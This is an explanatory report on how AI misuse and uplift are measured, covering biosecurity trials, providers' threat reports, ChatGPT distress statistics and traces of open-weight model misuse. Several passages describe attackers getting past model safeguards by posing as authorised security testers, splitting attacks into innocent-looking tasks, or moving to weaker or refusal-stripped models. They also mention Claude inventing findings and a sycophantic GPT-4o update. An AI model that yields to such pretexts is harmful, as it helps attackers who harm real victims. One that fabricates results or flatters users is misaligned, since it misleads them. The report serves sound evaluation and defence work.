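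The samples differed too. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, although few had much practical experience. Zhang and colleagues had 10 people without a science background, who each answered many questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience, who typically did one task each. Some had tested language models before and may have been better at using them. The 10 without a science background alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, so this part of the study was not a randomised trial. Alternation controls for differences in ability, but hundreds of answers from 10 people give little information about how much other people would vary.

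*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, advises against comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. It recommends measuring uplift separately for finding information, planning experiments, solving problems, carrying out the work and recovering from failure. On that approach, the two results are reasonably consistent, since the models of mid-2025 helped greatly with answering difficult questions, while their help in carrying out the work was modest and uncertain.

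### What a trial of 153 people can miss

A result that is "not significant" may mean that AI had no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. A trial's *statistical power* is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than either they or the outside forecasters they consulted had expected.

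With 76 people per group and 6.6% succeeding without AI, the success rate with AI would have to be about 20% for the trial to have 80% power. The calculation starts with the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would vary by chance:

standard error = √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 76] = 0.054

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors to count as significant. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all trials would fall short by bad luck. To succeed in 80% of trials, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger:

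detectable difference = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.054 = 0.134

Adding 13.4 percentage points to 6.6% gives 20%, so AI would have had to triple the number of people who finished, from 5 to about 15. The formula is approximate and less accurate when successes are rare. The stricter test that Hong and colleagues used gives about 21% or 22%.

The researchers calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12% of participants, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%.

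The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but does little to rule out a moderate one. A moderate effect could still be serious, because doubling the share of people who can complete a dangerous project would double the expected harm, other things being equal.

Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people per group. Detecting a 1.4-fold rise, the size of the pooled estimate, would take nearly 1,200. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, whose account comes from a co-author of the trial. Most of that was fixed cost, but few organisations could put more than 2,000 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. It is easier to gain statistical power by choosing tasks that more people can complete or by measuring partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did, although partial progress is further from the harm that governments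 worry about.

### A trial of 20 people

These limits are more severe in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Beam is the American company's first open-weight model. To help judge the biological risk of releasing it, Reflection AI gave ten people Beam and ten others Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. None of the twenty had studied science or gone beyond undergraduate education. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, which an expert then graded.

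| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, the group's average would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges the outlier, the small sample and the lack of statistical significance, and describes the trial as only one piece of evidence. But it also concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

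The trial cannot support that conclusion because nobody worked without AI. Comparing two models can show which helps more, but not how much either helps. Kimi K3 may have helped one participant a great deal if people with only a search engine would all have scored zero, but it may not have helped that participant at all if one in ten could have scored 56 with a search engine.

In Reflection AI's defence, a person who scores zero with a model can't have gained anything from it on that scale. The trial also suggests that most people with no scientific background cannot write a useful plan in five hours, even with a capable model. But for a catastrophic weapon, the rare person who succeeds matters most, and ten people are too few to estimate a rare success rate. Even if all ten had failed, the true success rate could have been as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. One of the ten Beam users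 scored above zero, which raises the upper limit for scoring anything at all to 39%.

Ten people per group are also too few to compare two models. If one group's expected success rate were 6.6%, as in the Active Site trial, the other group's would have to be about 64% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model doesn't materially add to the danger from comparable open-weight models. Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison for judging that added danger. On a written test about dangerous pathogens, the two models scored 61% and 60%, about twice the expert benchmark. These scores are better evidence that Beam is similar to existing models than the difference between two small groups of novices, but they don't show that either model is safe.

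In a separate test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biological requests, whereas most other open-weight models, including Kimi K3, refused 36% or fewer. If refusals held back Beam's users in the trial, part of its apparent safety would disappear once someone modified the weights to stop the refusals.

### Standards for trials

Researchers don't agree on what uplift means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses the term for help with real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. The paper offers common definitions and 33 guidelines, based on five principles. A trial should measure the ability that matters, show that AI caused any difference, state who the result applies to, use adequate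 statistics and let outsiders check the work.

Some of the guidelines address problems peculiar to AI, such as contamination, when people in the control group use AI anyway. This makes the groups more alike and hides part of the uplift. Active Site blocked AI tools on its computers and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to using AI occasionally. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Contamination will be harder to prevent as AI spreads through search engines and other everyday software.

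Another problem is that companies update their models during a trial. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 about two weeks before their trial ended and a new version of Claude in the final week. Researchers who keep the same models throughout know exactly what they have tested, but their results become outdated sooner.

The guidelines would also require stronger evidence for new claims about cause and effect, with a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. Zhang and colleagues' main result would pass, although no significance test can make up for weaknesses in how they assigned participants. Active Site's best result, that AI users did better at growing cells among people who attended nearly every session, would fail. Its *p*-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if AI had no effect, was 2.5%.

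A stricter standard reduces false alarms but makes real dangers easier to miss. Under it, researchers would need about 470 people per group instead of 250 to detect a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power. A company that kept its trial small would find it easier to report "no significant uplift". The upper end of the confidence interval is therefore more useful for a release decision than whether the result was significant. Active Site's pooled estimate makes an effect above 2.6-fold on a typical task unlikely, and a government can decide whether an effect just below that would be tolerable.

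Companies also have little time to run a trial before release. METR says they usually deploy a model days or a few weeks after finishing it, whereas the Active Site trial occupied four people for more than a year. METR proposes testing several models together about twice a year. A company could release a hosted model in the meantime and strengthen its safeguards if a trial later showed a problem. METR points out that this reasoning fails for releases that nobody can reverse. An open-weight model would therefore have to be tested before release.

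### Whether novices in a trial resemble attackers

Critics can object that novices are the wrong people to study, since a trained biologist can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, and so might gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes several kinds of attacker. Lone attackers gain information but still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool their skills. Insiders may already have access to a laboratory. States may gain little in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter when they have specialists and advanced equipment.

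Novices are worth studying because they far outnumber experts, so a model that made them competent would greatly increase the number of people able to cause harm. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, refers to meaningful help for novices. This justifies the Active Site trial, but its result can't be assumed to hold for experts. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed the effect of AI on participants' success at growing cells, but almost all the participants had very little experience. METR acknowledges that the trial covered only one threat model and expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

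The age of the models is a more serious objection. The trial ended in August 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same problems, including the choice of DNA fragments, which many participants had failed to do correctly. A repeat of the trial would probably show more uplift in that task. It is much less certain how many more people would complete all three core tasks, because Rodriguez and colleagues graded the models' advice, not what people did with it. Users may also have become more skilled at working with models since the trial. In 2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault.

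The old result still provides a baseline for new trials, an estimate of how many novices succeed with the internet alone. Because open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, a trial of a hosted model can also give early warning of what people will soon be able to download. But Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended, and in some fields open-weight models are only that far behind.

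Motive is harder to reproduce. No volunteer in these trials wanted to hurt anyone, and a committed attacker might work for years. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial, and they attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a page-long biography of an imaginary attacker to help them adopt that person's point of view. Pay and role-play can encourage effort, but they cannot reproduce an extremist's persistence or fear of arrest.

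Volunteers' lack of motive could make the measured uplift either too high or too low. Determined people would also do better without AI. If 60% of them would eventually succeed with only the internet, AI could raise their success rate by two-thirds at most, because it cannot exceed 100%. A much larger relative increase is possible among less determined people with a success rate of 6.6%. But uplift could be greater for persistent attackers if they learned to use the models better than volunteers did. The trials don't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

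### A precise effect that may not carry over

Researchers studying political persuasion can recruit far more people, because a participant needs only a computer and a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, testing 19 language models on 707 political issues. Hong and colleagues cite this work as an example of how informative trials with human participants can be.

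Training the models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train it this way, whereas users of a hosted model can usually only change the instructions.

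With so many participants, sampling error is much less of a problem than in the laboratory trials. But the people in the experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do so. If a conversation moved opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only 1% of voters had one, the average shift among all voters would be 0.1 points. The effect could be smaller still if opposing campaigns used the same methods, or if people changed their stated opinion but not their vote.

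The effect could also be larger in everyday use than in an experiment. A person might talk to a companion app every day for months, and the effect of a slight political slant could build up in a way that a single conversation would not reveal. To estimate the effect on a whole country, researchers would need to know how many people have such conversations and how often. A provider of a hosted model can count these conversations in its own records.

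## What providers see in their own usage logs

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can look for misuse as it happens. Since 2024, OpenAI has published threat reports on the misuse it finds, and Anthropic and Google now do the same. Unlike model tests and trials, these reports describe people who really were trying to deceive, steal or spy, but they are much less useful for judging how common such people are.

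### How a provider finds misuse

Providers usually start their search for misuse with automated *classifiers*, models that sort requests and answers into categories such as ordinary biology and possible weapons work. A classifier can block an exchange or flag it for staff. Investigators then examine the account behind the exchange, including its earlier requests and any network addresses it shares with other accounts.

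Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further and traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models.

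Investigators also rely on tips from outsiders. A research project called All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to a batch of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

Privacy limits how much staff can read. Providers can have a model summarise conversations without names or other identifying details and then group similar summaries, so that analysts see patterns of use instead of individual chats. This works better for measuring common uses than for catching a particular attacker, which requires the history of an individual account. For example, Anthropic wrote a summary for each of 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026.

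### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation by rival companies. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical of misuse.

In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until the products could no longer detect it. In another case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets.

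In the report's section on hacking, Anthropic tries to measure uplift, which it defines as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. It looks at speed, scale and depth.

| Aspect | An example from Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|
| Speed | Criminals went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours |
| Scale | A Russian-speaking group attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days |
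| Depth | The French-speaking activist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, which worked on at least four sites |

These measurements show what attackers did with AI. Anthropic had no control group, like the one in Active Site's laboratory trial, to show how the attackers would have done without it. Anthropic's view that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is an informed judgement and may well be right, but the logs can't confirm it.

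Anthropic judges the uplift to be limited in some cases. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave limited help, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and study design. Anthropic also warns against treating a model's autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

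### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's most disputed disclosure came in November 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it described an operation that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer, against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. (Some news coverage wrongly gave 30 as the number of organisations breached.)

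The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours.

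Anthropic estimates from the volume and pace of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a hacking campaign. If that means 80% to 90% of the labour a human team would otherwise have needed, each hour of human work achieved as much as five to ten hours would have without Claude (1/0.2 = 5 and 1/0.1 = 10). Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a similar figure in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying the work would have taken a team of about ten.

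Both estimates probably overstate the saving. Klein said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did beforehand. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Investigators of a break-in usually publish *indicators of compromise*, such as the network addresses the attackers used. As *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, other defenders can use these to look for the same attack. Anthropic's report included none. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the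 attack but said that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had truly accelerated. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

Other critics questioned the company's motives. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. Meta, which publishes open-weight models, had an interest too.

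Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses part of the criticism. It includes indicators for many of its cases, and some cases have outside support. Two months earlier, for example, Microsoft had described the Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. Such evidence can confirm that an attack took place and sometimes who was behind it, but not how much of the work Claude did, because only Anthropic has the conversations.

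### Output and impact

The amount of material a propagandist generates with AI is a poor guide to its effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little response from real readers, and rated the operation Category Two on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far such material spreads. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, largely because a radio station broadcast its material every day.

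OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations whose accounts OpenAI had banned. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, and a Russian one mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

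Yet the Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign material. The operators ran a supposed research centre, and much of what it published appeared to be original research by local employees, who seem not to have known whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI found an operation with unusual reach through its logs, but ChatGPT may have contributed little to that reach. The operators' reports are also weak evidence of impact, because people writing to a superior have reason to exaggerate.

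Google can also see some attacks from the victim's side, because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's cases and on use of Google's own model, Gemini. The latest edition, published on 16 November, also covers misuse of other companies' tools and describes attackers moving from simple requests to teams of AI agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that in one attack, which Google's researchers described earlier in the autumn, the attackers and their agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

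ITPro quotes Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that every attacker now uses AI in some way. If he is right, the number of attacks "involving AI" will soon be almost uninformative, and researchers would have to measure how much the AI contributed instead.

### What a denominator makes possible

Turning a count of cases into a rate requires dividing it by the total number of users or uses from which the cases came. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study of 832 banned accounts, reports that 67.3% of them, or about 560, had used AI to write malware. This percentage describes only the accounts Anthropic caught. It can't be applied to Claude's users in general, or even to all the hackers among them, because malware may be easier to recognise than other preparations for an attack.

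The total is just as hard to interpret. There were about 1,700 offending accounts if Anthropic caught half of them, but nearly 17,000 if it caught one in twenty. If it caught twice the share of these accounts, the number of bans would double without any change in misuse.

In October 2025 OpenAI published rates, though for distress rather than crime. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of serious mental health problems or of emotional dependence on it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so the shares can be converted into numbers of people.

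| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added up because one person can show several signs. They also don't give a yearly total. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million.

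These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. OpenAI points out that such symptoms exist in every society, and a service with 800 million users will have many who were already ill. Suppose that 1% of adults go through a suicidal crisis each year and that each crisis lasts eight weeks. In an average week, 1% × 8/52 ≈ 0.15% of adults would be in crisis, which matches OpenAI's figure even though ChatGPT has no effect in this invented example. People in distress may also be more likely than others to turn to a chatbot, which would raise the share among users further.

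The figures also do not show that ChatGPT is harmless. Many suicidal people never mention their suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, and ChatGPT may have helped some of those who do and harmed others. To separate these effects, researchers would need a control group or a comparison of the same users before and after a change in the model. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, would have allowed such a comparison. A rise in signs of mania during those days, followed by a fall, would have been much stronger evidence of harm than a single weekly estimate.

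Rare conditions are also difficult to count. If OpenAI's detection system found 90% of real cases of suicidal planning and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other users, it would report a true share of 0.056% as 0.15%, and about two-thirds of the people it flagged would be false alarms. If it missed half of the real cases and raised no false alarms, the same reported 0.15% would mean a true share of 0.30%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in method can change the results significantly, but it does not give error rates with these estimates.

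OpenAI also estimates that an update reduced the share of responses about self-harm and suicide that fell short of its standards by 65%. How much harm this prevented depends on the failure rate before the update, which OpenAI does not give in its announcement. A rate of 10% would have fallen to 3.5%, and a rate of 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one response on these topics a week, that would leave 42,000 or 4,200 failures a week. The new model met the standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous model. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to get them wrong, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use.

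### What the logs miss

Providers don't recognise some of the misuse recorded in their logs. Anthropic found a Chinese company that had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked to these personas, thinking they were real people. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In another case, an Iranian group used Claude to build spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into small pieces.

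Other content never enters the logs because customers send it through services with *zero data retention*, where the provider does not store it. The platform behind the chikungunya application used one of these services to hide its users' requests.

The denominator, the number of users, is uncertain even for a hosted model, because an account isn't the same thing as a person. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also says that the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at once to collect Claude's answers for training its own models. The French-speaking activist used stolen access keys for a month, so the requests appeared under the names of legitimate customers. Bans don't reliably keep people out either, since the operator of the scientists' platform was back within days.

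Many operations also use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently with other models. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, a second model to suggest replies for paid human workers and a third to make profile pictures. Each provider saw part of the scheme. If all three providers reported it, a reader adding up their cases would count it three times, but if each part looked innocent, none of them would report it.

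The providers also decide what counts as misuse. Anthropic lists rivals' unauthorised distillation of Claude as a harm area alongside fraud and weapons development. It also includes five biology cases, though it says it is not asserting that the scientists intended harm. Threat reports cover what customers do and leave out unintended actions by the companies' own agents. OpenAI used its own definitions of distress and warns that, as these change, later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

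Commercial interests affect what companies disclose. A provider can use a threat report to show that it is vigilant, advertise its models' capabilities, support regulation it favours or embarrass competitors. It may also have good reasons to withhold information, such as protecting customers' privacy or not teaching attackers how it catches them, and less good ones, such as avoiding lawsuits. Apart from one instance of distillation, Anthropic's published cases include no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families. Anthropic says these models have strong safeguards, which may explain this, but the published cases would look the same if misuse had gone undetected.

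Providers mostly can't see what happens after a conversation. OpenAI can see that a user talked about suicide, but not whether that person then called a friend or made an attempt. Anthropic says it can't observe an influence operation once the operation goes live, and has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data from then on.

Occasionally a user comes back and reveals what happened after using the model's help. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, hiding its purpose and dividing the work among many sessions. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, the group asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude, and Anthropic cannot see how the group uses them.

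## Traces of open-weight models that no one monitors

A developer that publishes a model's weights sees little of how people use them, just as Anthropic sees little of the Yemeni group's offline tools. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios. Researchers have to infer that use from downloads, modified copies, servers connected to the internet, and material that turns up after a crime.

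### Downloads, copies and servers

Downloads are the easiest trace to count because the platforms that host models publish the figures. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b show strong demand, but they don't represent 3 million users. A company's software might download the model again each time it starts a server. If that happened 100 times a day, the company would add 3,000 downloads a month, and a thousand such companies would account for all 3 million. Downloads can also undercount users, since one download can serve a whole university and copies that people share by hard drive aren't counted. Downloads are more useful for comparing models. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues used them to choose ten widely adopted model families, whose documentation they then examined.

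People who fine-tune a model often share the result on the same platforms and note which model they started from and what they changed. Researchers can count these copies and read their descriptions, which gives some evidence of how popular they are and what they are for. But researchers can't see the copies that people keep private, and a misleading description can hide a copy's purpose. Casper and colleagues say that Hugging Face and similar sites can struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, because there are so many.

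Servers that run models leave a different trace, because some are reachable from the internet so that other programs can use them. A researcher can scan millions of addresses and record which ones respond like model-running software. Some of these servers will also list the models they hold. The scan misses every laptop and every server behind a firewall, where a careful criminal would keep a model. It may also count a server twice if its address changes, or include decoys that security researchers run to attract attackers. If a scan found 10,000 servers, the true number would be 100,000 if owners exposed one in ten, or a million if they exposed one in a hundred. The scan wouldn't show which total was right, or what people were using the models for.

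Output recovered from crimes is the trace closest to actual harm. Police, hotlines and security firms can examine images, scam messages and malicious code, but only those that somebody has found and recognised as AI-made. The output also rarely shows which model made it.

### Sexual abuse imagery from modified image models

The best-documented harm from open-weight models is synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Most of the figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material online and works to have it removed. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before.

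That modest rise combines a jump in videos, from 13 to 3,443, with a fall in still images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 still images for 2025, so their number must have fallen by about a third from roughly 7,000 in 2024. It then rose steeply, and in the first half of 2026 alone the foundation's analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Some showed children under two, as the foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) notes.

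News reports describe the latest figure as a 40% increase, but this compares a six-month total with a twelve-month total. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025 and 1.8 times that of 2024. The 2025 total is also slightly uncertain, because *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 4,512 images instead of 4,586.

None of these numbers is an estimate of how much material exists. Each depends on several factors:

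images counted = images made × share posted where analysts look × share they find × share they recognise as AI-made

A rise in any of the four would raise the count. If the IWF searched twice as many places, it might count twice as many images even if offenders made no more than before. The last factor could lower the count as models improve. UK law treats an AI image that is indistinguishable from a photograph as a photograph, which helps the IWF get it removed. But analysts who can't tell the difference may also record it as a photograph, which would leave it out of the AI figures. The number of recorded images has risen since 2025 despite this effect, so production has most likely increased, though it is much less certain by how much.

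The number of images is also a poor guide to how severe each one is or how many children it affects. The IWF placed 65% of the AI-generated videos from 2025 in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos, and concludes that offenders use AI to make more violent material. Both figures come from videos that analysts happened to find, not from random samples, but the gap is wide.

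Reports from children come closer to a count of victims. The British service Report Remove lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken off the internet. According to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), the service received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate slightly more than doubled. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software, and one child can make several reports. The figures also leave out children who don't know about the fakes or the service.

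The IWF's totals don't separate open-weight from hosted models, but Casper and colleagues, citing IWF work from 2024 and later studies, report that modified open-weight image models are the most common tools for making this material. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* repeats the finding, but Casper helped write that too, so it adds little independent support. The finding also doesn't establish what share of the images open-weight models made, which could be 90% or 40%. The evidence predates the 2026 increase, and the new images may not come from the same tools.

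Hawkins and colleagues' 2025 study examined the modified image models that people share. It covers sexual and other fake images of real people, mostly adults, and identified the original models that people commonly adapt to make them. This is more informative than a count of ordinary downloads, because a general image model has many harmless uses, while a variant tuned to depict one particular woman has very few. But a study of shared models can't show whether a thousand people each made one image with a variant or one person made a thousand, and it misses variants that people trade privately.

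Casper and colleagues then looked at what the makers of these image and video models had said about safety. Only two of the technical reports mentioned removing harmful material from the training data, each in a few sentences. The companies may have done more than they reported.

Testing could show how easily each model produces abuse imagery, but making the images is a crime, even for researchers. The IWF has welcomed a British plan to let designated bodies, including the IWF, carry out such tests.

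### Text models without refusals

There is less evidence about text models. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, but they give no source for the number. It is plausible, given how cheaply testers have removed refusals from every model they tried. However, it is a count of files, so a person who modifies one model and posts it in five compressed sizes adds five to the total.

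The fact that a model doesn't refuse requests also doesn't show why people want it. Some want such a model for writing violent fiction, and others for security work of the kind Hugging Face did after its break-in. Casper and colleagues also cite research on variants tuned specifically for malicious tasks. These variants are better evidence of intent, but they don't show how often anyone succeeds with them. The person shown in a faked photograph can recognise it as fake, but a scam email from a modified text model looks much like any other, so its victims have no reason to report it as AI-made.

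### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream published an unusually detailed account of an attack by AI agents, reconstructed from an online archive of 1,395 of the attackers' own files. Over four days in July, up to eight agents worked in parallel against a government in Asia, switching techniques when blocked. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. They then probed a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

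*Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Dream would not name the government or share its data with Reuters. The *Financial Times* identified the target as Taiwan. The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry said that overseas attackers had combined manual work with AI agents against its agencies in July. This is good independent support for the attack and the use of agents, but it doesn't confirm Dream's figures.

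Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", though much of the coverage called it autonomous. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* quotes the firm as saying that such a system takes careful adjustment and "more work than 'just' running a model". Cris Thomas, a security specialist, likewise told Blanchard and Satter that a capable person had chosen the target and set the objective. Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026) notes that the agents used known types of weakness, such as predictable passwords, and no undisclosed software flaws.

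Dream's report does not identify the model the agents ran on, which is the important question for the debate about open weights. The attackers used open-source *agent software*, which gives a model its instructions, tools and memory, and can generally work with either a hosted or a downloaded model. The press often blurred the distinction between the software and the model. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) refers to eight open-source AI models, apparently meaning the eight agents, although it also quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck on the fact that the model was not identified. Lagonsin's summary mentions "public AI models", which could be hosted or downloaded.

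The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test. They wouldn't have needed that pretext if they had already stripped the refusals from a downloaded model. They may therefore have used an open-weight model as its developer released it, or a hosted model, in which case the provider may have a log of the whole campaign. The case shows what attackers can do with freely available agent software, but it can't be counted as a documented harm from open weights.

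Hogue-Spears adds that Dream published no technical indicators for other defenders to check, and that its report contradicts itself on whether the attackers managed to install a backdoor. Dream found the archive because the attackers left it where an outsider could reach it. More careful groups would not do this, so cases found this way will over-represent careless attackers.

### Attackers who move out of sight

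In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that capable attackers now have good reason to leave hosted models. Until GLM-5.2 came out, he writes, an attacker who wanted the best AI agents had to keep opening fake accounts and get past the model's safeguards. Even if the attacker managed this, the provider logged every request, so defenders who discovered the attack later could learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had limited criminals' use of AI agents.

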